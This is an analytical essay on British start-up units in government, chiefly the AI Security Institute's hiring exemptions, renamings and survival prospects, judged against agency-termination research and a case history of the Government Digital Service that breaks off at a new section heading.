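# British start-up units in government and the prospects of the UK AI Security Institute

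## What a start-up unit in government is

A start-up unit is a small team inside central government that ministers or senior officials set up to deliver something quickly. It includes outside specialists and has exemptions from normal procedure. British governments have founded several since 2010, and ministers like the comparison with business. In December 2024 Pat McFadden, then the senior minister at the Cabinet Office (the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the others), said he wanted the whole state to work "more like a start-up" (Markson, *‘Let’s make Whitehall more like a start-up’*, 2024).

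The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), which the press nicknamed the Nudge Unit, began in the Cabinet Office in 2010. Its job was to apply findings from psychology and behavioural economics to public policy.

The Government Digital Service (GDS) followed in 2011, also in the Cabinet Office, to rebuild government's online services. In April 2026, GDS launched a start-up unit of its own, CustomerFirst, as a two-year pilot of a more autonomous way to redesign services (Horton, 2026, *GDS launches "CustomerFirst" unit to drive end-to-end public service transformation*).

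The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI) dates from 2023 and builds AI tools for public services. It too started in the Cabinet Office.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), also set up in 2023, tests the most advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities and researches ways to make them safer. It was first part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

### How an ordinary directorate works

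Most policy officials in a department work in a directorate, a group of teams under one director. The Institute for Government's *Civil service grades* lists four senior grades, rising from deputy director through director and director general to permanent secretary. The permanent secretary runs the department and, as its accounting officer, is personally accountable for its spending. Ministers decide what the department should do and answer to Parliament for it. A director with a new idea therefore needs a minister who wants it, room in the budget and the agreement of more senior officials.

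The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires departments to appoint people "on merit on the basis of fair and open competition". The Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, interprets that duty in its *Recruitment Principles 2018* (2018). One of its commissioners chairs the competition for the most senior posts. Departments run the other competitions, and the Commission audits them.

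Treasury and Cabinet Office officials advise ministers, who issue pay guidance each year. Departments set pay for most staff within that guidance and must make a case to the Treasury if they want to exceed the limit. The Institute for Government's *Civil service pay* put the median salary at £33,980, with 0.57% of officials earning above £100,000, in figures mostly from 2024. The Chief Secretary to the Treasury, a minister, must approve any new appointment with a package above £174,000 or a bonus above £25,000, according to Civil Service World's *Departments get greater freedom to raise senior salaries without ministerial approval*.

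Large purchases and projects need approval too. Under rules that officials call spending controls, a department must get central consent before it spends on, for example, IT. The tax authority's technology programme needed 40 approvals until the government cut them to two in a pilot. The press release *Move fast, fix things* (2026) put the time saved at two to three months.

Civil servants can apply for any job in the service at any time, and because pay is capped, they usually have to change jobs to get a rise. The Institute for Government's *Moving on* blames excessive turnover on both of these, and on a culture that values generalists who move quickly above people who build up expertise. In 2023–24, 7.5% of officials left the civil service and a record 5.2% transferred within it. Machinery of government changes, in which the prime minister creates, abolishes or merges departments or moves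 functions between them, probably contributed to the transfers. Civil Service World's *Proportion of officials leaving the civil service falls* mentions the creation of DSIT in 2023 as one of the likely causes.

### Which rules a start-up unit escapes, and who lets it

"Start-up unit" is not a legal form. Hannah Keenan writes in *A collaborative taskforce can help a government deliver its priorities* that "taskforce", a common label for such teams, is not a formal designation and does not necessarily come with any powers. A unit has separate permissions, each granted by whoever is responsible for the rule in question.

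The Civil Service Commission is responsible for the recruitment rules. The 2010 Act lets it exempt appointments from open competition where the needs of the civil service justify this, and its *Exceptions* lists ten categories, including temporary appointments, secondments and highly specialist skills. Departments can usually make temporary appointments without the Commission's approval, but they need it in advance for anyone at director grade or on a director's salary. They also need it for any fixed term longer than two years, as Kate Owen explains in *Exceptions to recruitment on merit*.

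AISI's hires often reach the salary threshold, because an AI engineer can earn as much as a director. In 2024 AISI raised the problem with the Commission. The people it wanted were used to going from application to first day in about a week, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The two organisations developed a pilot of "class approvals", in which the Commission sets the type of role and the selection method, including technical and behavioural interviews, and AISI can appoint within those limits without a separate request for each person. AISI reports regularly to the Commission, which publishes the names of senior appointees. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 AISI appointments dated April to October 2025, from head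 of alignment to software engineer, all of them temporary and for 24 months.

Exceptions are politically sensitive because open competition exists partly to stop ministers from handing out jobs. After several appointments in the summer of 2024 drew public interest, the Commission reviewed the exceptions that departments had granted themselves in July and August. It was largely satisfied with the procedures and made six recommendations. DSIT's *Response* to questions about its own exceptions that summer cited AISI's technical staff, whose skills the civil service lacked.

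AISI's advertised roles are also outside the civil service's pay framework for digital specialists, according to the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*. Most offers for technical roles fall between £65,000 and £145,000. AISI reaches these figures by adding an allowance to a fairly normal base salary. At the highest level, the allowance is £70,395 and the base salary is £74,605. On salary alone, that total is below the level at which the Chief Secretary must approve it. AISI can also hire technical staff of almost any nationality, while its other staff must meet the usual civil service nationality rules, as the AI Security Institute's *Careers* explains.

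A start-up unit is freed from the normal chain of command by its sponsor, the minister, prime minister or senior official whose backing gives it money, access and exemptions. When the government appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth to chair AISI's predecessor in June 2023, he reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary (*Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*). Later ministers have offered similar terms more widely. Darren Jones (2026), then Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister, told Parliament that new taskforces would have "freedoms to operate outside normal administrative rules". In practice this meant quicker hiring on short contracts, procurement with fewer layers of approval, more tolerance of risk and a minister as direct sponsor.

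AISI had less freedom over spending, at least on paper, than the label "start-up" suggests. The June 2023 announcement promised the "agility and delegated authority" of the Vaccine Taskforce, the pandemic unit that served as its model. But a background note to the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), as the unit was then called, states that it "plays by the same rules as the rest of government". DSIT's permanent secretary remained its accounting officer, and the usual Treasury controls applied. AISI's documented freedoms therefore mostly concern staffing.

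Some of these permissions would survive a change of government better than others. The Commission acts under statute, so its approvals need not lapse when a prime minister leaves, although the case for them rested on an urgent government priority. A direct line to Downing Street lasts only as long as someone there wants to hear from the unit. The 24-month contracts bring in specialists whom a generalist career system would not produce, but they then expire unless the department obtains an extension or uses another exception to make the person permanent.

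In *Government taskforces are not a long-term solution*, Keenan raises the objection that "government by taskforce" may crowd out reform of the wider system. Recruitment rules that are too slow for AI researchers may also be too slow for other people, and exempting one team reduces the pressure to fix them.

### The four names of AISI

The government announced the unit in April 2023 as the AI Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million, according to Computer Weekly. (A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many uses.) On 7 September 2023 it became the Frontier AI Taskforce. According to a ministerial statement to Parliament, the new name reflected the unit's role in evaluating risk from the most advanced systems.

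On 26 October 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced that the work would continue in an AI Safety Institute. The institute launched the following week at the AI summit at Bletchley Park. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that its mission was to minimise surprise from rapid advances in AI. The institute was not a regulator and would not take responsibility for any company's decision to release a model.

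On 14 February 2025 the Labour technology secretary, Peter Kyle, gave the unit its fourth name, the AI Security Institute, which kept the initials AISI. Kyle insisted that the work would not change, but the change was a little more than cosmetic, because his announcement, DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, also ruled out a focus on bias, which the 2023 paper had listed among the things to evaluate. AISI still had that name in July 2026, when the government announced that it would move from its first home to a new office for the prime minister and cabinet, as Tech.eu reported in *UK government AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance launches* (2026).

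### What the founders meant by "startup"

Hogarth wrote four progress reports between September 2023 and May 2024, borrowing the format from business. "Effective start-ups send regular updates to investors," he wrote in the Frontier AI Taskforce's second report (2023).

Hogarth used "start-up" to mean, first of all, technical hiring. When he arrived in June 2023, DSIT had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, who had three years' experience. He measured progress by the research team's total years of frontier AI experience, which reached 50 after 11 weeks, 150 by the end of October and 168 by January 2024. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, called this total the "core KPI", or key performance indicator. He conceded that the government could not match AI companies' pay and tried to attract researchers with the mission instead.

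The other early theme was speed, for which Hogarth gave career officials a good deal of credit. He brought in Oliver Ilott, who had run the prime minister's domestic private office, as director. The taskforce paired outsiders who knew the technology with insiders who knew how to get things through Whitehall, though the start-up language makes the insiders' role easy to miss.

By May 2024 the emphasis had moved to output. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) lists three "products" under the heading "And now we ship": results from safety tests on AI models, a free software library called Inspect for running such tests, and an interim international scientific report on AI safety, for which the institute provided the secretariat. The team had grown to more than 30 technical researchers. The institute kept describing itself as a start-up after Hogarth's reports ended. Ilott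 and the chief technology officer Jade Leung called AISI a "cutting-edge start-up in government" in *Our First Year*, and the AI Security Institute's *About* still describes it as designed "like a startup in the government", with the authority of the state and the agility of the private sector.

These documents are good evidence of what the founders intended but weaker evidence of achievement. The team's total years of experience is an input, and one senior recruit can add a decade to it without improving any test. The progress reports also served as job adverts and included invitations to apply.

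### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

The comparison with a start-up is partly accurate. AISI began small, hired specialists fast, released early versions of its work and depended heavily on a few backers. A sponsor resembles an early investor in that the unit has little other support if the sponsor withdraws.

AISI has no customers in the commercial sense. It gives Inspect away, and governments use its findings without buying them. It recruits researchers by offering freedom "without product pressure". It does need AI companies to be willing to work with it, because pre-deployment access (a developer's agreement to let AISI test a model before release) began as a voluntary arrangement. But this makes the companies suppliers rather than customers, and their goodwill is a poor measure of whether AISI's work is useful.

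Staff at a start-up unit in government own no shares in it. A private start-up can add equity to a modest salary, whereas AISI offers a salary of at most £145,000 on its published scale and a civil service pension. Those who stay through the hard early years gain nothing financially from the institute's later growth beyond ordinary promotion. This probably makes keeping people harder than attracting them, since AISI has to rely on its mission, rather than equity, to persuade them to stay.

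The most important difference for judging the record of such units is that they cannot go bankrupt. A company that runs out of money closes. A government team is funded from a departmental budget and closes when ministers or officials decide to close it. They may do so while it is doing well, or keep it open for years after it has stopped being useful. A unit's survival is therefore mainly evidence that it has kept a sponsor, whereas a firm's survival is some evidence that customers want what it makes, though imperfect because investors may fund losses for a long time.

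### Four outcomes

A unit is absorbed when it loses its separate identity and its staff or functions pass into a larger body. The work may well continue, and the result may be good for the public. A unit in decline keeps its name but loses powers, money, key people or influence. Decline is harder to date than absorption because no one announces it.

A spin-out leaves the civil service and becomes a company or charity, wholly or partly owned by others. It gains freedom over pay and can sell its services, but gives up some of its place inside government.

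Lasting establishment means that a unit still has its own identity, and enough money, staff and influence to do its job, after its first sponsors have gone. An Act of Parliament can help by making the unit a statutory body, one whose existence, duties or powers are set in law. Ilott and Leung wrote in November 2024 that the government planned to make AISI a statutory body, which they thought would give it power and independence. But a unit can last for years without a statute, and a statutory body can still lose its budget and its best people.

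One unit can pass through several of these. It might decline after its sponsor resigns and merge into a larger body, and part of its team might then leave to form a company. Any verdict on the unit therefore depends on when it is made. A new name or host department is also weak evidence by itself. AISI has had four names, and its team remained recognisable through each change.

Several kinds of evidence help in judging which outcome to expect. Survival statistics give a base rate for how long government bodies last, though they group together very different bodies, and theory suggests why some should outlast others. Case histories can establish the order of events, such as whether a unit lost its powers before or after its sponsor left, but there are few of them and the famous units get most of the attention. Audits and trials help show whether a unit did any good, which is a separate question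 from whether it lasted. AISI's own record can be compared with those of the earlier units, though much of it comes from AISI. Proposals for a new legal form set out what a government could do, but cannot show whether the next prime minister will want to do it.

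## What theory and survival statistics say about how long government units last

Political scientists have argued since at least 1950 about whether government bodies become safer as they age. If the early years are the most dangerous, AISI, now in its fourth year, has already survived some of the worst. But if a unit is safest while its founders hold office, AISI lost that protection when Rishi Sunak's government lost the July 2024 election.

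Nearly all the evidence concerns agencies, which have their own formal identity. A start-up unit is usually a team inside a department, so any base rate for start-up units drawn from this evidence is rough.

### Does age protect a unit?

The classic reason for thinking that it does comes from Herbert Simon and his colleagues, who wrote in 1950 that every agency seeks allies among legislators, the people it serves and other interested groups, and relies on their support to survive. In *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), the economist Anthony Downs added that an agency's ties to the people it serves strengthen over time, so older agencies are less likely to die. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, restate this as a testable prediction that the risk of closure should be highest immediately after an agency's creation and fall steadily from then on.

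If Downs is right, a start-up unit is in most danger at the beginning, when its sponsor is almost its only ally, and it should find other people who would complain if it closed. This is harder for a central unit than for an agency that pays farmers, because a central unit's clients are mostly other departments, which may see it as a rival. GDS, for example, set out to rebuild online services that departments already ran. AISI's closest equivalent to clients are the officials who use its findings and the researchers who use its free testing software, and neither group has much influence on elections.

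Theories of "rational agency design" predict the opposite. Politicians who create an agency know they will one day lose power, so they protect it in advance, for instance by writing it into law. The agency is then safest at the start and becomes more exposed as the coalition behind it breaks up. Carpenter and Lewis point out that this fits badly with Downs, because new agencies should not be the most likely to die if their founders protect them so well. They also mention a hybrid, in which the risk starts low, rises as the founding coalition breaks up and falls again once the agency has found new supporters.

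Later governments can also undo the protection. *Agency Problems and the Politics of Administrative Reorganization*, which follows Swedish agencies from 1960 to 2014, argues that governments often reorganise to remove constraints that their predecessors built in. A start-up unit has few such constraints. Most of its freedoms come from a sponsor's backing, so the safe period probably lasts about as long as the sponsor stays in place.

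Carpenter and Lewis offer a third account, based on learning. A politician creates an agency without knowing whether it will be competent or do what its founders wanted. News about the agency is rare and usually bad, because agencies seldom get coverage unless something has gone wrong. Carpenter and Lewis model these failures as a Poisson process, so they occur at random moments but at some average rate, which the politician has to infer from the few that have happened.

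Closing an agency is expensive and practically irreversible. The government has to pay off staff, placate the people the agency served and often build a replacement, since the work usually continues. Politicians therefore wait to see how an agency performs before deciding whether to close it. Closures are rare at first because little is known about how the agencies perform, become more common as bad news accumulates, and then become rarer again because the agencies that remain have long records without a disaster.

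This account seems the most useful of the three for AISI, although two of its assumptions need changing. First, a start-up unit is easy to close. Many of AISI's specialists are on 24-month contracts and there may be no statute to repeal, so a politician has less reason to wait and the dangerous period could come earlier. Second, politicians are more likely to hear about AISI's failures than its successes. A serious incident involving a model that AISI had tested would be front-page news, but an incident that its testing helped to prevent would probably never become public. AISI may therefore look worse than it is to a politician who learns mainly from events.

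### The advantages of being marginal

Dan Breznitz and Darius Ornston, who study how governments promote new industries, start from innovation rather than the survival of agencies. Earlier scholars had credited a powerful central "pilot agency" with steering a country's industrial development. In *The Revolutionary Power of Peripheral Agencies*, Breznitz and Ornston (2013) accept that such an agency may help mature industries grow, but they argue from the cases of Finland and Israel that radical policy experiments are more likely at the edge of the public sector.

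Breznitz (2026), a set of lecture slides, makes three points about agencies with little money or formal power. They are less vulnerable to political interference, they work with people outside the usual policy circles who bring new ideas, and they have to keep inventing new projects because they cannot protect their successful ones. The list ends with the claim that success leads to stagnation.

Politics can also undermine the arrangement from outside. In *The Politics of Partial Success*, Breznitz and Ornston (2018) describe peripheral agencies that developed new policy instruments. These instruments transformed national economies once mainstream bodies adopted them on a larger scale. Breznitz and Ornston argue that this is less likely to work as innovation policy becomes more politicised.

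A small unit that does well is therefore likely to attract more interest from ministers and to become less inventive as a result. AISI has close ties to outside researchers, as peripheral agencies do, but it had a large budget and the prime minister's backing from the start, so it spent little or no time on the margins, where ministers might have left it alone.

How far this theory applies to AISI is unclear. Breznitz and Ornston developed it from economic development agencies to explain radical innovation where it had occurred, so we can infer little from it about small agencies that stayed small and achieved nothing. It also concerns a different outcome from Downs's, since an agency can stagnate for decades without closing. Political attention might well keep a unit alive while making it less innovative. In that case, the advice to find powerful friends is sound for survival, and the advice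 to stay out of sight is sound for innovation.

### British agencies and the ministers who inherit them

*The politics of agency death* (James, Petrovsky and colleagues, 2016) is the most relevant statistical study for a British unit. It covers UK executive agencies between 1989 and 2012. Ministers delegate the delivery of particular services to these agencies, each of which has its own chief executive and targets. The data come from a project described in the University of Exeter's *Chief executive succession and the performance of central government agencies*. The team recorded each agency's budget, staffing, sources of funding, lifespan, media coverage and performance.

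James and colleagues tested whether the risk of closure rose after a change of government, prime minister or departmental minister, and when the politicians in charge differed from those who had founded the agency. They concluded that "politics trumps performance". Ministers tried to make their own mark by closing agencies that previous ministers had created, and high media attention strengthened this tendency. Agencies that missed their targets were no more likely to close than others, and replacements performed no better than the agencies they replaced. Agencies that depended less on money voted by Parliament had some protection from closure.

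If the result also applies to start-up units, good work will not protect them from a new minister. This is uncertain, because official targets are an imperfect measure of an agency's performance, and a better measure might have shown some effect. But the two factors that did matter both count against AISI, which gets a lot of press for its size and depends on public money.

*Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism* (Greasley and Hanretty, 2016) covers different British bodies over a similar period. Its 723 arm's-length bodies include regulators, research councils, advisory committees and tribunals, but not executive agencies. Greasley and Hanretty compiled the list from official yearbooks for 1985 to 2008 and checked each apparent closure against parliamentary records and newspapers.

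### From an annual risk to a chance of survival

Studies of this kind estimate a hazard rate, which in annual data is roughly the probability that an agency closes in a given year if it was still open when the year began. An agency that closed in 2001 is therefore left out when the rate for 2002 is calculated.

Greasley and Hanretty counted 420 closures in 5,713 agency-years, where one agency-year is one agency observed for one year. Dividing the closures by the agency-years gives an average hazard of 7.35% a year. An average agency therefore has a 92.65% chance of getting through any one year. To last five years it has to do this five times in a row:

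0.9265 × 0.9265 × 0.9265 × 0.9265 × 0.9265 = 0.68

That is a 68% chance of lasting five years. Over ten years the same calculation gives 47%, a little worse than a coin toss.

The calculation assumes that the risk is the same every year, which conflicts with all the theories about age. It therefore gives AISI, after three years, the same 68% chance of lasting another five as on the day it opened. That figure is too high if the risk peaks around the fifth year, as the American data suggest, and too low if the risk falls from the start, as Downs thought.

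Greasley and Hanretty also report that the median age at closure was ten years. This figure excludes bodies that were still open in 2008, so it does not measure the typical lifespan of a British agency.

The risk of abolition varied widely between kinds of body. Greasley and Hanretty expected agencies to last longer where closing them would damage the government's credibility. Investors in a water company, for example, want to know that the rules will not change after they have built the pipes, and an independent regulator reassures them only if ministers are unlikely to abolish it. As expected, regulators faced about half the annual risk of bodies that existed to represent consumers or other groups. Bodies that mainly supplied expertise faced an estimated risk about a quarter lower than those representative bodies, but the statistical evidence for this difference was weak.

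Legal form also mattered. Executive public bodies, which have their own legal personality, and non-ministerial departments, which have no minister at their head, had a little over half the risk of advisory bodies, which rarely have a separate budget. AISI falls between these types. It has a substantial staff and budget, like an executive body, but it supplies expertise from inside government and has no power to regulate.

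Higher public debt was associated with a higher risk of termination for agencies in their third to seventh years, but a lower risk for younger and older ones. AISI is in that age range, but the pattern may not hold today, because debt in the data never exceeded 52.5% of national income and is now far above that.

### Does a change of party matter?

Greasley and Hanretty found no sign that governments close agencies because ideological opponents created them. They used budget speeches to place each government on a left-right scale, then measured the distance between the government that had founded an agency and the one now in office. The estimated effect of this distance on closure was almost exactly zero. This surprised them, since a British government with a majority faces few obstacles to abolishing an agency.

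*Agency termination in the UK* reports similar findings about the "bonfire of the quangos", the coalition government's announcement in October 2010 that it would cut the number of public bodies. Advisory bodies were five times as likely as other types to be on the list for abolition or merger. An agency's age also affected its chances of being listed, but political turnover had no significant effect.

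This finding and that of James and colleagues can both be true, although they seem to conflict. A new minister may want to make a mark without disagreeing with the predecessor's politics, and may even belong to the same party. British ministers change jobs often, so a measure of the political distance between governments misses most changes of minister at an agency. The studies also looked at different kinds of body. Executive agencies carry out ministers' own policies, which probably makes them more likely targets for a minister who wants to reorganise something.

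Greasley and Hanretty offer several explanations for their result. Governments may avoid closing their opponents' agencies for fear that the opponents will later close theirs. Or agencies may respond to new ministers quickly enough that closing them would achieve nothing. AISI's history fits the second explanation fairly well. The Labour government kept a unit that a Conservative prime minister had founded, but renamed it and ruled out work on bias. A reshuffle may therefore be a greater danger to AISI than an election, and either is more likely to lead to an instruction to change than to closure.

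### The American dispute over immortality

The modern statistical argument began in the United States with Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), which compared the federal agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973. Of 421 agencies, 27 had closed, or about 6%. Kaufman concluded that agencies were very durable, though not immortal.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, objected that Kaufman's method was bound to find durable agencies. An agency that opened in 1930 and closed in 1950 is missing from Kaufman's data because it did not exist in either of his two years. Kaufman also looked only at agencies within executive departments, which may be less likely to be closed than others.

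Lewis instead followed 426 agencies that the federal government created between 1946 and 1997, checking each one year by year. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had closed. He gives this as 62%, although 251 out of 426 is 59%. The criticism of Kaufman's method seems decisive, because comparing the agencies that exist at two dates misses any that were created and closed in between.

Party politics had a large effect in Lewis's data. The annual risk of termination was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the founding one, and about twice as high when a single party held both the presidency and Congress. Agencies created when one party controlled both were about 20% less likely to survive ten years if the other party later controlled both. Given the British results, an estimate for AISI probably should not use these figures.

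Two of his other findings may apply better to Britain. Agencies created by Congress through statute were about half as likely to close as those created by the executive alone. If the British average risk were halved to 3.7% a year, the chance of lasting five years would rise from 68% to 83%, and the chance of lasting ten from 47% to 69%.

That would be a large gain, but a statute might not produce it in Britain. Repealing a US federal law requires agreement between separately elected institutions, while a British government with a majority can usually pass a repeal itself. Politicians also probably legislate for the agencies they most want to keep, so some of the difference probably comes from their commitment rather than from the law.

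Temporary agencies were the other group with a very different risk, which Lewis's estimates imply was three to four times that of permanent ones. This is partly true by definition, since a temporary agency is supposed to end. Still, it suggests that changing from a "taskforce" to an "institute" in October 2023 may have helped AISI more than a new label normally would, because officials expect a taskforce to finish.

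Carpenter and Lewis used the same agencies to test whether older agencies are less likely to be closed. The risk of closure rose after an agency's creation, peaked at about five years (an age AISI will reach in 2028) and then declined. Their learning model had predicted this pattern, but Downs's argument does not predict it.

The average does not rule out closure late in a unit's life. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on the effects of new technology, and closed it in 1995, after the Republicans had won a majority. The stated reason was to save money. According to Carpenter and Lewis, many Republicans also resented the office's expansion into subjects outside its original remit, such as health care, an expansion that the previous Democratic majority had overlooked. This is an uncomfortable precedent for AISI because the office was also a public body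 that gave expert advice on technology, and it was still open to attack after 23 years.

### When the parent department goes first

A unit can also lose its parent department. The Institute for Government's *Making and Breaking Whitehall Departments* (2010) notes that a British prime minister can reshape departments "at the stroke of a pen", and ranks this among the office's most powerful tools. One prime minister created DSIT, AISI's first parent department, in 2023, and a later one abolished it.

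The agency studies do not capture this risk well. An agency with its own legal personality can move from one department to another with its staff and budget largely intact. A team that is only part of a department has to be placed elsewhere when the department disappears, and whoever plans the reorganisation can merge it with other teams without announcing a closure. But a prime minister who values the unit can also use a reorganisation to bring it closer to Downing Street.

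### What counts as a death?

All these rates depend on how researchers define the death of an agency, and their definitions differ. Lewis counts an agency as dead only if it has lost all its functions, or has changed its name, location and function together. An agency that has only changed its name or moved intact into a larger organisation still counts as alive.

Greasley and Hanretty count many more changes as the death of an agency. In their view, a reputation belongs to a particular named body, so a merger, replacement or change of name can destroy it and force outsiders to form their judgements again. When Ofcom, the communications regulator, took over the work of the Independent Television Commission and four other regulators in 2003, they coded the commission as dead, although Ofcom continued to regulate television. They also coded the Apple and Pear Research Council as dead that year,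 when its work passed to the Horticultural Development Council, which they coded as surviving.

A base rate for how often government units end means little until one has decided what counts as an ending. If a change of name counts, AISI has already ended three times in about three and a half years, a rate of roughly 86% a year. If only the loss of its function counts, AISI's rate is zero.

Name changes seem the wrong thing to count for AISI. Greasley and Hanretty count them because outsiders have to reassess a body that is no longer the one they knew. But the same team carried on under each of AISI's names, so AI companies and foreign governments had little to reassess. The loss of bias as a subject in 2025 changed AISI more than any of its new names did, but the unit was still far from losing its whole function.

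A broad definition of termination also groups very different outcomes together. Slides by the research team at the University of Exeter list closures, mergers, absorptions and privatisations among the ways governments have reduced their number of agencies. A unit that became a profitable company would enter Greasley and Hanretty's data as a termination, as would one that ministers had shut for incompetence.

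Survival studies don't measure decline in units that stay open. In 2010, for example, the coalition government considered abolishing the Food Standards Agency but kept it open and took away its responsibility for food labelling and authenticity. This would count as a success in a survival study. Three years later, after horse meat was found in ready meals labelled as beef, the National Audit Office and the chair of the relevant parliamentary committee both linked the scandal to those changes.

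Libgober (2023) suggests avoiding this problem by tracking people instead of agencies. Whether an agency has survived is often open to interpretation, but a person's salary and presence on the government payroll are not. He proposes this method to find out whether American officials suffer when their agency performs badly. It would also suit start-up units, since much of a small expert team's value lies in what its members know. If AISI kept its name, budget and office but lost most of its senior researchers within a year, survival statistics would not reflect the loss, while a staff count would show the damage immediately. However, departures do not always indicate a problem, because specialists on two-year contracts also leave healthy units.

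### Units too small for the data

Most start-up units would not have entered these datasets. Lewis excluded purely advisory bodies, research institutions and offices too small for an entry in the official government manual. The yearbooks Greasley and Hanretty used list public bodies with a recognised legal or administrative status. A team within a ministry could open, flourish and close without appearing in any of these sources. Researchers have recognised this gap, and UKRI's *Structure and Organisation of Government Project* set out to map changes within ministries as well as between them in Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands over three decades.

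The omission probably makes the survival estimates too high for start-up units. A team inside a department has no statute or legal personality, and a minister can close or merge it without asking Parliament. In the agency data, those features go with higher risk. Politicians also know least about new, experimental units. This suggests that a typical start-up unit's chance of keeping a separate identity for five years is below 68%, perhaps well below.

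AISI's work could continue even if AISI closed. As Lewis notes, governments usually transfer the functions of the agencies they close, and they rarely give up an activity once they have legislated for it. No statute requires the government to continue AISI's work, but somebody in government will presumably still need to know what the most advanced AI models can do. The chance that British officials are still testing such models in 2031 is therefore probably higher than 68%, even if the chance that they work for a separate body called AISI is lower.

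## Case history: the Government Digital Service

GDS turned 15 in 2026. A British public body has about a 32% chance of lasting that long at the average annual risk of termination in Greasley and Hanretty's data, so GDS has done well if the measure is whether its name survived. But in that time it lost its founders, some of its policy work and its control over departments' IT spending. It then regained that control in a merger, and between 2024 and 2026 it moved to a new department twice. Its founders and its critics disagree about why it declined, and the order of events helps to choose between their explanations.

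### Lane Fox's blueprint and Maude's backing

British governments had set up central digital teams before GDS. *Back to the bad old days* (Margetts, 2016) lists the Office of the e-Envoy, which Tony Blair founded in 1999, the E-government Unit that replaced it in 2004, and Directgov, which lasted until 2010. Helen Margetts, of the Oxford Internet Institute, says this record made her a little sceptical of GDS at first.

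The plan for GDS came from outside the civil service. The coalition government that took office in 2010 asked Martha Lane Fox, an internet entrepreneur, to review the state's presence online. According to *Dynamic capabilities of the public sector* (Kattel 2022), she recommended a central team with absolute control of the user's experience across all government digital channels. Its chief executive would report directly to the cabinet secretary, the country's most senior civil servant.

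The argument for a central team was also commercial. In 2009 fewer than 20 companies received 80% of the government's £16 billion annual IT spending, according to OECD figures that Kattel cites. Two years later a parliamentary committee blamed a series of IT failures on dependence on a few suppliers, a shortage of expertise inside government and a lack of central governance.

Francis Maude, the Cabinet Office minister from 2010 to 2015, became the unit's sponsor. Mike Bracken, who had led The Guardian's digital transition, became its first executive director in 2011. The Institute for Government counted 20 staff in 2010, before the formal launch, and 500 in 2015.

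### How GDS gained power over departments

Maude secured spending controls and political cover for the unit, according to Global Government Forum's *Mike Bracken, former head of the Government Digital Service (GDS)*. Departments now needed GDS's approval for major IT projects, so a small team could influence far more spending than its own budget and object when a department wanted another long contract with one of the usual suppliers.

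The controls originally had a wider purpose. Three former government digital leaders recall in Computer Weekly's *Fixing government digital transformation* that officials at the centre had little idea which contracts departments held, what they cost or when they ended, and that GDS had to get some of the data from suppliers. The team wanted a single public list of current and planned work across Whitehall, which would have shown where departments had common needs. The list never appeared, and the controls became just a system for approving spending.

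GOV.UK, the single government website, gave GDS a different kind of power. It replaced Directgov, which the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had run, and then the departments' own sites. Departments then had to publish through a system that GDS designed and ran, so GDS no longer had to persuade them about each page. GDS also assessed new online services against a common standard, but a department could ignore a bad result unless someone senior in the Cabinet Office insisted that it comply.

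The early results brought GDS a lot of admiration. GOV.UK won the Design Museum's Design of the Year award in 2013. At the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency in Swansea, GDS and the agency's digital team rebuilt services while cutting operating costs. Bracken put the cut at 19% in two years, in a panel discussion reported in *The rise and fall of GDS* (Ross, 2018). He thought the project had worked because "nobody was looking": Swansea was a long way from London, and the permanent secretary let the teams get on with it. If he is right, the project is good evidence of what GDS could do with a willing partner, but little evidence of what it could make an unwilling one do.

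### From websites to shared platforms

By 2015 GDS also wanted to provide common software for tasks such as taking payments, sending notifications and checking identity, which departments would use instead of buying or building their own. It called this plan "government as a platform".

The Economist's *The sad tale of Britain's Government Digital Service* (2020) describes Submit, a GDS product that would have let any official create an online form in three clicks. Submit needed a department to sponsor it, and none did. Departments would also agree on a project with GDS and soon afterwards launch their own version. Permanent secretaries lobbied to take over GDS's powers on spending and standards. Opponents tried twice to persuade David Cameron, then prime minister, to remove Maude.

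Some of this resistance was territorial, but permanent secretaries also had a serious objection. If a benefits system depended on GDS's software, they would still have to answer for its failures as accounting officers, without having the power to fix them. Moving a department's web pages to GOV.UK carried much less of that risk. A civil servant who worked with GDS also told The Economist that GDS tended to oversimplify what departments did, and that its web-only approach terrified ministries with reliable mainframes.

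### More money and less reach

Maude left the Cabinet Office after the May 2015 election, and Matt Hancock succeeded him. Bracken resigned in August after hearing that GDS faced a large budget cut, according to Computer Weekly's *Revealed*. Other senior managers left too.

In November the chancellor, George Osborne, announced £450 million for GDS over four years instead of the expected cut. ITPro's *Government Digital Service gets £450m mega-budget* puts this at £112.5 million a year, up from £58 million. *Spending Review 2015* (Marrs, 2015) reported that GDS then had 425 full-time staff and 210 contractors. In August 2016 Margetts put its staff at 700 and its budget at £112 million.

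It is unclear how much of the money was new. The Register's *GDS £450m investment probably an 'accounting fudge'* (2015) notes that the Cabinet Office's own statement did not give the £450 million figure. The statement listed £282 million for running costs and up to £90 million for capital, to cover property programmes as well as digital ones. One analyst suspected that the Treasury had simply counted the rising cost of Verify, GDS's online identity system, which a cyber security programme had previously funded. In *Louise Haigh* (Haigh and Hancock, 2015), Hancock confirmed to Parliament that GDS had a £450 million allocation, but this does not show whether GDS could do more with it.

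The business case for the settlement, which Bracken had written before he left, excluded DWP and HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority. This mattered more than the accounting, because Whitehall's two most significant users of IT did not have to follow GDS's strategy. GDS therefore came out of 2015 with a bigger budget but less authority, so its funding was a poor measure of its health.

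### The 2016 dispute over breaking it up

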